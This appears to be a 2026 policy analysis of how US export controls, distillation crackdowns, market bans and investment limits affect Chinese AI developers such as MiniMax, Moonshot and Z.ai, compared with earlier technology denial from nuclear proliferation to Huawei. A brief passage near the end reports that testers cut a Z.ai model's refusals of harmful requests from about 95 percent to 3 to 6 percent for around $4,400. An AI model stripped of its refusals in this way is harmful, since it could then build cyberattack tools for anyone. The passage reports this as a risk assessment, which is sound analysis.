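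Z.ai's response is more encouraging for Khawam. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a redesign of an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says the new design matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, Z.ai made up for part of the delay with its own engineering, although GLM-5.4 may also contain distilled data.

There is some evidence that Chinese firms pay for data. The Hacker News reports that laboratories have bought records of other users' conversations with American models, and tilmanr and Schaeffer list purchased training environments among the things Chinese firms get from the United States. But the purchases of conversations began before the crackdown, and buying copied outputs is still distillation. A large increase in spending on original data, for example by hiring experts to write solutions, would be better evidence that the crackdown had changed how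 firms work. None of the reports describes such an increase, or a leading developer giving up on its next model.

In October, DeepSeek's researchers put the gap with American models at three to six months. They now reportedly estimate that it could grow to nine months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) attributes the pressure on Chinese AI firms to both export controls and the distillation crackdown. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also discusses the two together.

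On that estimate, the combined restrictions would delay Chinese developers by three to six months, and the loss of distillation would account for only part of that. The delay is serious, but it is short enough to suggest that these companies can do more than copy. The gap could keep growing if distillation stayed blocked, because Chinese firms would have more to work out for themselves with each American model they couldn't copy.

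A nine-month gap could also reduce what Chinese developers earn from their models abroad, where customers can choose an American model instead. The gap would matter less in China, where a developer's competitors would have fallen behind too.

### Deterrence or obstruction?

A deterred firm could copy an American model but decides that it isn't worth the risk. An obstructed firm still wants to copy it and can't. Both end up with less copied data, so the firm's latest model won't reveal which it is. The firm's behavior might:

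| What to watch | If firms are deterred | If firms are only obstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on well-defended models | Fall, even though some would succeed | Continue, with more failures |
| American models with weaker defences | Firms leave them alone | Firms switch to them |
| A temporary lapse in defences | Little copying resumes | Copying resumes quickly |
| Firms with the most to lose from sanctions | Stop first | Behave like the others |

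Most of the evidence so far suggests that restrictions obstruct Chinese firms rather than deter them. Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models as soon as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became difficult to access. All 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the Alibaba-linked group came after the White House memorandum in April, even though Alibaba's New York listing and US operations should make it one of the easiest firms to deter. DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly trained on GPT-6 Astra's outputs after Bessent's threat in July.

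This is evidence against empty threats, though, which Khawam never claimed would work. His proposal remains untested because Washington hasn't yet both punished a firm for distillation and offered it a way out. If it did so to DeepSeek and left Moonshot alone, comparing what the two firms did next would help show whether the proposal works. American companies would have to pool their records to make that comparison, since a fall in DeepSeek's traffic to Claude could just mean that DeepSeek had moved to Gemini.

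## What do earlier attempts to deny technology show?

Governments were denying technology to their rivals long before AI, and in most of the cases that lasted long enough to judge, the rivals kept wanting it. The clearest exceptions are countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and scholars disagree about how much the denial of technology influenced their decisions.

### Nuclear weapons

Scholars who study the spread of nuclear weapons ask a version of Sun's question. Some explain the spread by demand, meaning a country's reasons for wanting the bomb, and others by supply, meaning its ability to make one.

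Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, described three sources of demand. A country may want protection against a foreign threat, its scientists and officers may gain from running a weapons programme, or its leaders may see the bomb as the mark of a great power. Sagan thought each motive explained some cases well and others badly. For example, he concluded that French leaders mainly wanted prestige. West Germany and Italy faced much the same Soviet threat as France without building a bomb. People often attribute France's bomb to the Suez crisis of 1956, when American and Soviet pressure forced French troops out of Egypt, but France had begun secret weapons research in 1954.

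He also had a practical reason to study demand. By one estimate, about thirty countries already had the industry and expertise to build a bomb quickly, so controls on materials and equipment could not stop all of them.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, concluded that supply, meaning a country's ability to get nuclear weapons, explains their spread better than demand does. He collected data on transfers of sensitive nuclear technology, such as weapon designs and enrichment equipment, between 1945 and 2000. Countries that received this help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and so were countries above a certain level of industrial development.

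Only nine countries acquired the bomb in that period, three of them (Israel, China and Pakistan) with sensitive help, so a few cases strongly influence the result. The countries that most wanted the bomb probably also looked hardest for a supplier. Kroenig controlled for several measures of motive, but a government's determination is hard to measure, so some of the apparent effect of supply may be an effect of demand.

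Egypt shows what denial can do. From the 1960s it asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive nuclear help, and both refused. It never built a bomb, but it kept looking for a supplier for decades. China's own programme shows that the timing of denial matters. The Soviet Union supplied parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1958 to 1960 and trained Chinese technicians. China tested its first weapon four years after that help ended.

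Kroenig also says that supply can influence demand, because leaders who could easily build a bomb are more tempted to build one. If that is right, restricting supply weakens demand, which is the opposite of what Sun expects for AI.

South Africa and Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons they already had, so a lack of supply cannot explain their decisions. South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s and destroyed them in 1991. Its president, F.W. de Klerk, said the country had built them because of the Soviet threat to southern Africa, which had almost disappeared by 1989.

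Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed. Public support for keeping them rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993. Parliament still voted in 1994 to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a non-nuclear state, and the last weapons had left by June 1996. Sagan gives the treaty much of the credit. He argues that by the 1990s a new nuclear power would have been grouped with Iraq and North Korea, rather than with the United States and Britain as in 1960. The treaty also made Western threats to withdraw economic aid more believable, and it let Ukraine accept American money for dismantling the weapons without appearing to sell them.

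Reducing demand is also difficult. When the United States promises to defend an ally with nuclear weapons, the ally has less need for its own, but the promise also reinforces the idea that great powers rely on them. Farago (2025) warns that norms and democratic government may not be enough to restrain American allies that face a growing nuclear threat.

### The Soviet embargo

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members, which included Japan and most of NATO, agreed on lists of restricted goods, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. Over time, American officials worried less about finished products and more about the knowledge needed to make them. A 1976 Pentagon report recommended controlling even ordinary commercial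 computers, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

The embargo probably delayed Soviet computing, but nobody knows by how much. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain had an interest in the controls looking effective. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) report his figure in *Hard Then, Harder Now* but doubt that anyone can separate the effect of the controls from everything else that held the Soviet Union back. Shortly after Mountain's estimate, the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

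The Soviets bought or stole much of what CoCom tried to deny them. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers, and investigators traced them to milling machines that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had sold in breach of the rules. In computing, the Soviets relied heavily on copying. In the late 1960s they decided to model their main line of large computers on IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. When the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, IBM was already selling the System/360's successor. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, has the same weakness, because the original developer can release a better model while others are copying the last one.

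ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says CoCom, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, worked "for all intents and purposes". Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* agrees, but adds that the controls were easier to maintain because the Soviet bloc had chosen to trade little with the West. Lind and Mastanduno think the main cause of the Soviet Union's technological lag was probably its economy, which could not spread foreign technology through industry even after acquiring it. All three accept that the West stayed ahead, and differ mainly over how much the embargo contributed.

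China has been much better than the Soviet Union at using the technology it gets. The Hoover Institution's *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* argues that innovation depends more on how an economy is organised than on trade restrictions, and that China has some of the same organisational problems the Soviet Union had. Recent progress in Chinese AI makes that comparison look weak. For example, DeepSeek has released free code for Huawei's chips, while Soviet industry struggled to spread technology in this way.

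Forty years of embargo did not reduce the Soviet government's demand for Western technology, which lasted until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. In 1994 the member states disbanded CoCom, the committee that coordinated the embargo, because its target no longer existed.

### Rare earths

Rare earths are metals used in products such as electric cars, wind turbines and medical equipment. China dominates their production, and in 2010 it restricted exports after a diplomatic dispute with Japan. The prices of some rare earths rose by as much as 4,500 percent, according to NDTV. China dropped its export quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

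Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, measured how manufacturers responded to the rare-earth restrictions. They worked out how much each industry depended on rare earths and used a language model to sort the relevant patents. Industries that depended heavily on rare earths increased their rare-earth-related innovation and their exports more than other industries did. In their model of the world economy, the new technology made up for the losses from the restrictions.

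An invented example shows why this can happen. Suppose a factory uses 100 kilograms of a rare earth a year at $50 a kilogram, and its engineers could develop a method that needs a fifth less:

Saving at the old price: 20 × $50 = $1,000 a year

Saving after a tenfold price rise: 20 × $500 = $10,000 a year

If developing the method would cost the factory $5,000 a year, it is worth doing only after the price rises. The example assumes that the factory has no good replacement for the metal. If it could easily switch to another metal, it would do that instead of learning to use less. Alfaro and colleagues found that rare earths are hard to replace, so the response to the 2010 restrictions fits what directed technical change predicts for such inputs.

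The same reasoning helps explain why MiniMax worked so hard to reduce its use of computing power. But computing is one of an AI developer's largest costs, whereas a carmaker needs only a small amount of rare earths for each car. The carmaker can pay ten times the old price and keep producing while its engineers look for savings. A start-up that had to pay ten times as much for computing might run out of money before it found any.

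Manufacturers learned to get more from each kilogram of rare earths, but they still wanted them. New suppliers had a harder time. The American company Molycorp reopened a large mine in California, then went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. China still processed more than 70 percent of the world's rare earths when it imposed sweeping new controls in 2025, according to Thakare and Verma in *How China’s Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification*.

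Molycorp's failure shows that renewed competition from a cheap foreign supplier can ruin a new domestic one, which supports part of Brookings' case for selling chips to China. However, Beijing protects Huawei from such competition by blocking most H200s.

### Supercomputers, Huawei and ZTE

In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the world's fastest supercomputer. A year later another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place using processors designed in China. The ban may have sped up work on those processors, but it didn't start it, since an earlier processor from the same line was already running a supercomputer in 2011.

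The restrictions on Huawei lasted longer and did more damage. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American suppliers realised they could legally keep selling to it from their overseas factories. In 2020 Washington closed that gap by extending the ban to foreign goods made with American technology. Kilcrease's CNAS study *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026) finds that Huawei lost access to many rich countries' markets. The company kept its share of the world telecoms market by selling more in China and in developing countries. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, which the controls should have made nearly impossible, though the chip was probably expensive and hard to make in large numbers.

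Huawei had relied heavily on American companies for chips and software. When US restrictions cut off that supply, Huawei had a reason to make its own, and Lind and Mastanduno think it may have ended up stronger. The restrictions failed if they were meant to make Huawei less interested in advanced technology, but the US government never settled on an aim. Kilcrease notes that officials might have wanted to punish Huawei for breaking sanctions on Iran, slow its expansion or destroy it.

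Washington treated ZTE, a smaller Chinese telecoms company, differently. In 2017 ZTE admitted breaking American sanctions and agreed to pay $1.2 billion and replace some of its managers. It then violated the agreement, so in 2018 the Commerce Department cut it off from all American goods. Washington restored its access soon afterwards in exchange for a second settlement, which still applies. By then President Trump had spoken to Xi Jinping and reportedly wanted to ease tensions during trade talks.

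ZTE may be the closest precedent for Khawam's proposal to punish Chinese laboratories for distillation. The US government objected to specific conduct by one company, imposed a penalty that threatened its survival, and offered a settlement. ZTE settled twice, having broken the first agreement. But it only had to obey American sanctions, and could keep improving its telecoms equipment. Moonshot could likewise stop copying Claude and still want a better model.

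### How often does pressure work?

Kilcrease compared 20 cases of American economic pressure, from the embargo on Cuba to recent tariffs on Canada and Mexico. She rated each a success, a failure or mixed, according to whether the United States achieved its stated goal. She counted a goal as achieved even if something other than economic pressure was responsible. Venezuela, for example, moved from failure to mixed after American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in 2026.

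She also judged whether the pressure gave the target's leaders a political reason to do what Washington wanted. Counting her ratings gives this result:

| Effect on the target's incentives | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved them towards American demands | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly moved them | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Did not move them, or made them worse | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The three cases in the top row are South Africa's apartheid government and two campaigns against Libya, one over terrorism and one over weapons of mass destruction. All four attempts to deny technology are in the bottom row: CoCom, the restrictions on Huawei and ZTE, the controls on Chinese AI and chips, and the export controls on Russia after 2022.

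The AI and chip controls are the only success in the bottom row. Kilcrease rates them a success because their goal was to delay China, and China had not managed to reproduce the most advanced chipmaking machines. She also thinks that denying a country technology tends to encourage it to develop its own. Her study therefore supports Sun's argument about incentives but contradicts the claim that the controls failed.

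Kilcrease deliberately chose cases with a range of results, so her finding of five successes in 20 cases doesn't show how often economic pressure works. The link between incentives and success is also partly built into the ratings, because when Washington's goal is to change a government's mind, a success almost has to involve changed incentives. Kilcrease judged both incentives and success herself, though she discussed the success ratings with other experts, and knowing how a case ended may have affected how she judged the incentives.

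Her comparison of Libya and North Korea is more informative than the totals. Both were dictatorships under heavy sanctions, and both had reason to fear an American attack after the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Muammar Qaddafi gave up his weapons programme that year. It was expensive and ineffective, he was still years away from a bomb, and sanctions were stopping him from modernising Libya's energy industry. North Korea's leaders kept their programme because they saw the bomb as the guarantee of their survival.

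Libya is good evidence that restricting supply and reducing demand can work together. Qaddafi would have had more to give up if his nuclear weapons programme had been close to success. But a lack of technology alone did not make him stop. He kept trying for years and bought help from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. He gave up once better relations with the West had become worth more to him than an unfinished programme.

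### What carries over to AI firms

An AI firm should be easier to discourage than North Korea, which fears a foreign invasion, because a firm can abandon frontier models and survive. 01.AI did so, although its founder had to give up an ambition.

Discouraging a whole industry is much harder than discouraging a few governments. CoCom mainly targeted one government, and only nine countries built nuclear weapons in 55 years, whereas China has dozens of companies making competitive models. South Africa destroyed its bombs without losing customers to another country, but if Moonshot stopped training models, its customers would go to its competitors.

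AI firms can also change methods quickly. Moonshot's reported switch to distilling Google's and Meta's models took about two months. Iraq, by contrast, tried and failed to enrich uranium with centrifuges, chemical methods and lasers between 1981 and 1991 before settling on electromagnetic separation. Chipmaking is also much slower to change. Kilcrease estimates that China would need more than a decade to replace the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines with its own. Earlier attempts to deny technology are therefore a better guide to controls on chipmaking equipment than to restrictions on model outputs.

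Delay may matter more in AI than it did with nuclear weapons. A bomb acquired five years late is still useful for decades, but a model released a year late may already have lost most of its customers to a better one, and its developer will soon need more computing power to train the next. In this respect AI is more like Soviet computing, where being a few years behind was a recurring disadvantage. Denial therefore has to continue for as long as Washington wants the gap to last.

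The prestige of advanced AI works against Washington's efforts to restrict it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped make a new nuclear arsenal a source of shame, but no treaty does that for a powerful language model. DeepSeek's models seem to have won its founder favour with the Chinese government.

Trade also affects AI firms differently from governments considering nuclear weapons. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose work Kroenig summarises, argues that governments committed to foreign trade and investment are less likely to seek nuclear weapons because they don't want to put that business at risk. MiniMax also depends on foreign business, but that gives it a reason to build better models, because they are how it wins customers abroad.

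## Which measures could change the payoff itself?

Sun thinks American policy should address the demand for capability as well as its supply. He suggests attracting AI researchers, setting conditions on the use of Chinese AI in allied markets, and developing AI faster in the United States and allied countries. A measure acts on demand only if it lowers what a model is worth to a firm that already has it. Setting conditions on use does this, developing AI faster sometimes does, and attracting researchers doesn't.

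### Researchers and rivals

Sun reports that about 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, and wants immigration and academic exchange policies that keep more of them in the United States and allied countries. But researchers are an input, like chips. Losing half its training team would make Moonshot's next model harder to build without reducing what customers would pay for it.

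Even on Sun's theory, talent policy has an advantage over chip controls, because losing researchers doesn't make a firm more dependent on subsidised Chinese computing and so doesn't set off his feedback loop. Beijing could respond by stopping researchers from leaving, as it did with the founders of Manus.

Faster allied development can lower what a Chinese model earns, because foreign customers can buy something better. Its effect on the incentive to improve is less certain, because that incentive depends on how much more a firm earns with a better model. In an invented example, a model three months behind the frontier earns 60, one nine months behind earns 25, and one 15 months behind earns 15. A firm would spend 20 to avoid slipping from three months behind to nine, because it would earn 35 more. If American developers speed up, the same 20 might only keep the firm nine months behind instead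 of 15. The firm would then earn only 10 more, so it would do better not to spend the 20.

A smaller acceleration could have the opposite effect. A firm that had been staying three months behind without much effort might have to spend heavily to keep its customers. Anyone who managed to distil the better American models would also get a better model of their own.

Sun's remaining direction, which he calls deployment, does affect the payoff. He suggests making companies disclose where a model came from, and opening markets only to AI products that meet content and security standards. He also wants the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investments in American companies, to review Chinese AI firms' commercial partnerships.

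### What American companies use

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives investigated the American market for Chinese open-weight models for seven months. Their 20 November 2026 report for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee uses as examples Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the House report's findings that Chinese models accounted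 for 41 percent of downloads over a year from the leading site for open models, and that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones.

The chairmen compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. DoorDash's experience suggests that most models would be much easier to replace. The company told investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. That should reassure the chairmen somewhat, and it also means that Chinese developers could lose these users quickly if a better alternative appeared.

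American restrictions on using Chinese models mostly cover government work. Some departments have banned models such as DeepSeek's, but private companies may use them, according to a July CNBC report quoted on Slashdot. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) explains that the list limits what the Defense Department may buy, and that private companies doing business with the government must also comply with it.

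Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen, who made 12 recommendations, want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These bans would reduce the reward for Chinese developers only slightly, because federal agencies probably pay them almost nothing now. Airbnb could presumably keep using Qwen for customer support, unless it also worked for the government.

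### What a free model earns

A foreign government can take little direct revenue from a firm that gives its model away. Airbnb and DoorDash both told investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreements with them, so even a ban that covered Airbnb would not cost Alibaba any sales to Airbnb.

A firm that releases its models openly can still gain from foreign users in other ways. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that people who build on Qwen may become customers of China's cloud companies, and that DeepSeek's fame showed start-ups how an open release can attract investors and staff. Open release also suits a firm that is short of chips, because users run the model on their own. Bans abroad would reduce these benefits, but how much is hard to measure.

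Moonshot has been trying to turn its foreign users into direct revenue. In August it was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host Kimi K3 on their clouds, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which cites Reuters. Moonshot wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue from K3 services. If the three clouds together earned $500 million a year from K3, Moonshot would get up to $150 million, equal to half its annualised revenue in June.

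Such a deal would be especially valuable to Moonshot because the American companies would supply the chips. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said in Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* (2026) that sharing revenue would turn the cloud companies from buyers into stable partners. The talks were at an early stage and might not have led to a deal.

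Washington could block a deal like this much more easily than it could stop people downloading K3, because the partners would be three large American companies. Sun wants CFIUS to review this kind of commercial partnership. Blocking the deal would remove income Moonshot could otherwise expect from a strong model, without making the model harder to train.

The House Homeland Security Committee report notes that some new licences for Chinese open models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If more foreign companies start paying, a ban on using the models will remove more revenue.

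### What a ban would cost MiniMax

A ban should hurt MiniMax more than most Chinese developers, because it made $70.8 million outside mainland China in the first half of 2026 and only $45.7 million inside, according to Bu. In the first nine months of 2025, 28 percent of its revenue from outside the mainland came from customers in the United States, 33 percent from customers in Singapore, and 39 percent from customers elsewhere, including Britain, Germany, South Korea and Israel.

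The table below shows what bans of different breadth would have removed from the half-year's results if those proportions held in 2026. The last column assumes that MiniMax earned its average gross margin, 17.9 percent, in every market.

| Markets closed to MiniMax | Share of revenue lost | Revenue lost | Gross profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17% | $20 million | $3.5 million |
| All foreign markets except Singapore | 41% | $47 million | $8.4 million |
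| All markets outside mainland China | 61% | $71 million | $12.6 million |

A joint American and allied ban that left out Singapore would cost MiniMax between 17 and 41 percent of its revenue. The exact share is uncertain because the rest of the world includes countries, such as India and Brazil, that might not join. These percentages are an upper limit in one respect, because they assume that every customer in a banning country stops paying. A ban limited to government and critical infrastructure would cost MiniMax far less.

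The lost gross profit is small compared with the $297 million that MiniMax spent on research in those six months. It would equal only about 3 percent of that spending even if the company lost every foreign market except Singapore. Investors are paying for the research because they expect sales to grow, so a ban would work mainly by lowering those expectations. At the annualised revenue of $800 million that MiniMax claimed in August, a loss of 17 to 41 percent would be $136 million to $325 million a year, which investors would surely notice.

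Chip controls may make a market ban less effective in the short run, even though both are meant to hold back the same firms. If MiniMax lost its American customers to a ban, it could use the same chips to serve Chinese customers who are waiting because chips are scarce. If the Chinese customers paid nearly as much, MiniMax would lose only the difference in price. A firm with plenty of spare chips would lose the whole profit on the American sales.

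Foreign markets also make up a shrinking share of MiniMax's revenue. Its mainland revenue grew more than fivefold in a year, while its revenue elsewhere roughly tripled. The mainland's share rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent, so a ban would have cut off a larger share of its revenue in 2025 than in 2026.

Moonshot's exposure is harder to estimate. Li reported in June that its paying users abroad had grown by 400 percent and that its products had reached more than 200 countries and regions, but neither figure measures how much of its revenue comes from abroad. DeepSeek, with its state-backed investors, is probably the least exposed of the three.

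### Disclosure and conditions

Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's main model, on a base model from Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny, the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. The House chairmen want an "AI bill of materials", which lists the components in an AI product, and a standard for recording where models come from. If Cursor's customers knew about the base model, some might leave, which would give Anysphere a reason to choose another.

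Disclosure would have less effect where the buyer already knows the model is Chinese. Engineers at Airbnb and DoorDash deliberately chose Chinese models because they were cheap and worked well. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies will always ignore security to save money. If he is right, disclosure will change few of these companies' decisions.

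A government would still need disclosure to enforce a ban, because anyone can download a model, adapt it and rename it. The Atlantic Council found that spyware makers have long evaded restrictions by opening subsidiaries in other countries. An AI developer could similarly sell its models through resellers.

Unlike a ban, conditional market access would give Chinese firms that want American customers a reason to fix security flaws in their models. The United States could admit any Chinese model that passed a security test. Researchers cited by the House chairmen found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions a politically sensitive subject, and the test could check for this.

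But the condition would reward security without reducing the reward for capability, because a secure model that wrote better software would still earn more than one that wrote worse software. It might also raise that reward for firms that passed, by keeping out competitors that failed. China's registration system doesn't reduce the reward for capability either.

### Investors

Limits on investment could deprive Chinese AI firms of much more money than bans on sales. Z.ai's share sale in July raised about 28 times as much as the company earned from customers in the first half of the year. The company joined the MSCI China index at the end of August (STAR Market Daily, 2026). Funds that track the index now have to buy its shares, so some American savers probably own part of Z.ai without having chosen to.

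According to the Atlantic Council, the Treasury has begun screening American investment in foreign technology, but its rules deal mainly with semiconductors. The Council wants them to cover offensive AI capabilities too. Extending the rules to all frontier developers would make advanced capability less rewarding for the founders and early investors of Z.ai and MiniMax, who profit when new investors bid up the shares. It would affect ByteDance and Alibaba less, because they can pay for research out of their other businesses.

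How much an American investment ban would lower the reward depends on who would replace the American investors. Z.ai and MiniMax are preparing to list on the Chinese mainland, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). MiniMax signed its first formal agreement for the listing in May, months after selling shares in Hong Kong. A ban would lower the reward only to the extent that mainland investors paid less for shares than foreigners or couldn't supply enough money. Otherwise, it would mostly change who owned these companies.

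### A cheaper American model

A free American open-weight model as good as K3 would take users from Chinese developers in every country, including those that would never ban Chinese AI. The House chairmen recommend a national effort to build such models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the committees also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

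DoorDash's ability to replace most of its Chinese models quickly suggests that this could work fast. Firms hoping to charge for open models, such as Moonshot, have the most to lose. If the clouds could offer an equally good American model for free, they would have little reason to share 30 percent of their revenue.

In the invented example, the firm could train a frontier model for a payoff of 40 or use a free model for a payoff of 20. If a better free model made the firm's product worth 50 instead of 25, the payoff from using the free model would rise to 45. The firm would then stop training, even if its own frontier model were still worth 100. The release of DeepSeek's models seems to have affected 01.AI in much this way.

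However, Washington would have weakened this firm's incentive to train by giving it a strong model for free, which would defeat the purpose if the aim was to keep Chinese firms from having that capability. Beijing might also pay its own developers to keep training, so as not to depend on free American models that could stop with the next version. The measure makes most sense for someone who worries more about Chinese influence over foreign users than about what Chinese firms can do.

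Countervailing duties, the tariffs governments often use to cancel out subsidies on imports, look much weaker. The House chairmen complain that Chinese developers survive heavy losses with the help of state funds and subsidised computing, but a downloaded model doesn't pass through customs, and a free one has no price to tax. Even if the United States found a way to charge a duty on paid services, it would be small, about 1 percent for a firm with Z.ai's revenue that received Yizhuang's largest voucher. State investments are much bigger, but American law treats buying shares as a subsidy only when it departs from what private investors would ordinarily do. That would be hard to show for DeepSeek, since Tencent and CATL invested too.

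### Beijing's own priorities

Sun describes Beijing's strategic signals as "beyond American reach". But other governments can at least negotiate over them, and Beijing doesn't seem to have settled all of its priorities. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open-source AI, then for "security and controllability", and finally for better safeguards against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government hasn't decided how to balance openness and security. He also warns that in Chinese official language, "control" means more than preventing an AI system from going rogue.

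Around the same time, Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing whether to limit foreign access to the country's most advanced models (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). Analysts warned in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) that the rules might soon change. A strict limit would cost Chinese developers more than any American ban, because it would close every foreign market at once. Beijing would presumably be acting to protect its own security or technology, but MiniMax would still lose its foreign revenue.

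Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could persuade officials to restrict open models. The danger of such attacks has grown since he wrote in August. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. For an estimated $4,400, testers cut the Z.ai model's refusals of harmful requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, and anyone could use such a model against Chinese banks as easily as American ones.

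Several events in November also suggest that official priorities could shift, though each has a less hopeful explanation. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that described AI escaping human control as a real and present danger but announced no limits on Chinese firms. Officials may be worried about Chinese laboratories, or they may want arguments for restraining American laboratories, which have the strongest models.

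In the same month, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. New laws could force firms to spend more on testing, which would slightly reduce their profit from each model. But Chinese rules on generative AI already require equal emphasis on development and security, and developers have improved their models rapidly while these rules have been in force.

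Talks between the United States and China have produced less. Chinese regulators made no firm commitments on distillation at Chengdu and may have been buying time. Even a promise to stop distillation would only remove one way to gain capability, without making capability less valuable.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November, which he hopes other governments will adopt during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks. No government has to accept it, and a model that humans fully control could be as profitable as one they don't. A country might reasonably sign such an agreement and still try to build the best model in the world.

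An agreement would lower the payoff from frontier training only if it limited training itself or made the most capable models illegal to sell. Both sides might accept such an agreement for the same reason as the two firms in the invented contest, which would have been better off if both had coasted, though either would have been worse off coasting alone. A limit on both sides would solve that problem if each could check what the other was doing. American developers would have to accept the limit too, because otherwise they would take the customers that Chinese firms gave up.

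A change in Beijing's tone alone would probably have little effect on Moonshot or MiniMax, whose rewards come mostly from customers and investors. A legal limit would affect them much more. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing model weights, and Beijing's treatment of Manus shows that it will give up a company's profits when it thinks security is at stake.

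### If foreign markets close

Losing foreign customers could also push Chinese firms towards the state, which is a problem for two of Sun's proposals because they involve restricting the firms' foreign business. If the United States alone had closed its market in the first half of 2026, mainland customers would have supplied 47 percent of MiniMax's remaining revenue instead of 39 percent. If every foreign market except Singapore had closed, they would have supplied 66 percent, making MiniMax more like the state-dependent firms Sun describes.

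Most of those mainland customers are probably private companies, so relying on them isn't the same as relying on the government. But a firm with no foreign customers has more to lose if Beijing cancels its registration. If foreign investors also left, the firm might need state funds, as DeepSeek did.

Huawei's experience supports the worry, since losing its markets in many rich countries didn't make it less ambitious. But Huawei had a large existing business to fall back on, which MiniMax lacks.

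Even without a ban, MiniMax has been adapting its models to Chinese chips and was preparing a large domestic computing cluster in August, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026). A ban would probably speed this up. But there is little evidence that the state pays as well for better models as foreign customers and investors do, so the company would most likely become poorer and more obedient, with somewhat less reason to reach the frontier.

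Conditional access carries less of this risk than a ban, because a firm that can win back its foreign customers still has a reason to protect that business from Beijing. But the firm would have to believe that meeting the conditions would restore its access. After Washington's handling of the H20 and H200 chips, a Chinese firm might reasonably expect the US to change the conditions once it had met them.

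## What would a strategy combining supply and demand measures require?

Sun named some directions for a strategy combining supply and demand measures but did not design one. Such a strategy would have to compete with three others that already have supporters. The strategies differ mainly in what they assume about incentives.

| Strategy | What it assumes about incentives | Finding that would defeat it |
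|---|---|---|
| Tighten and enforce | Firms will keep wanting capability, but high costs can keep them behind | Chinese models keep pace after Washington closes the rental and smuggling routes |
| Sell older chips | Firms that can buy good American chips will invest less in Chinese ones | Beijing keeps refusing the chips, or Huawei expands just as fast anyway |
| Accept near-parity in models and use the larger American stock of compute | Chinese incentives needn't change, because most of the gain comes from using AI widely | A Chinese model does serious harm despite China's lack of chips, or American compute brings little economic gain |
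| Combine supply and demand measures | Firms will change their conduct to protect their income | Firms that believe in the relief on offer carry on as before |

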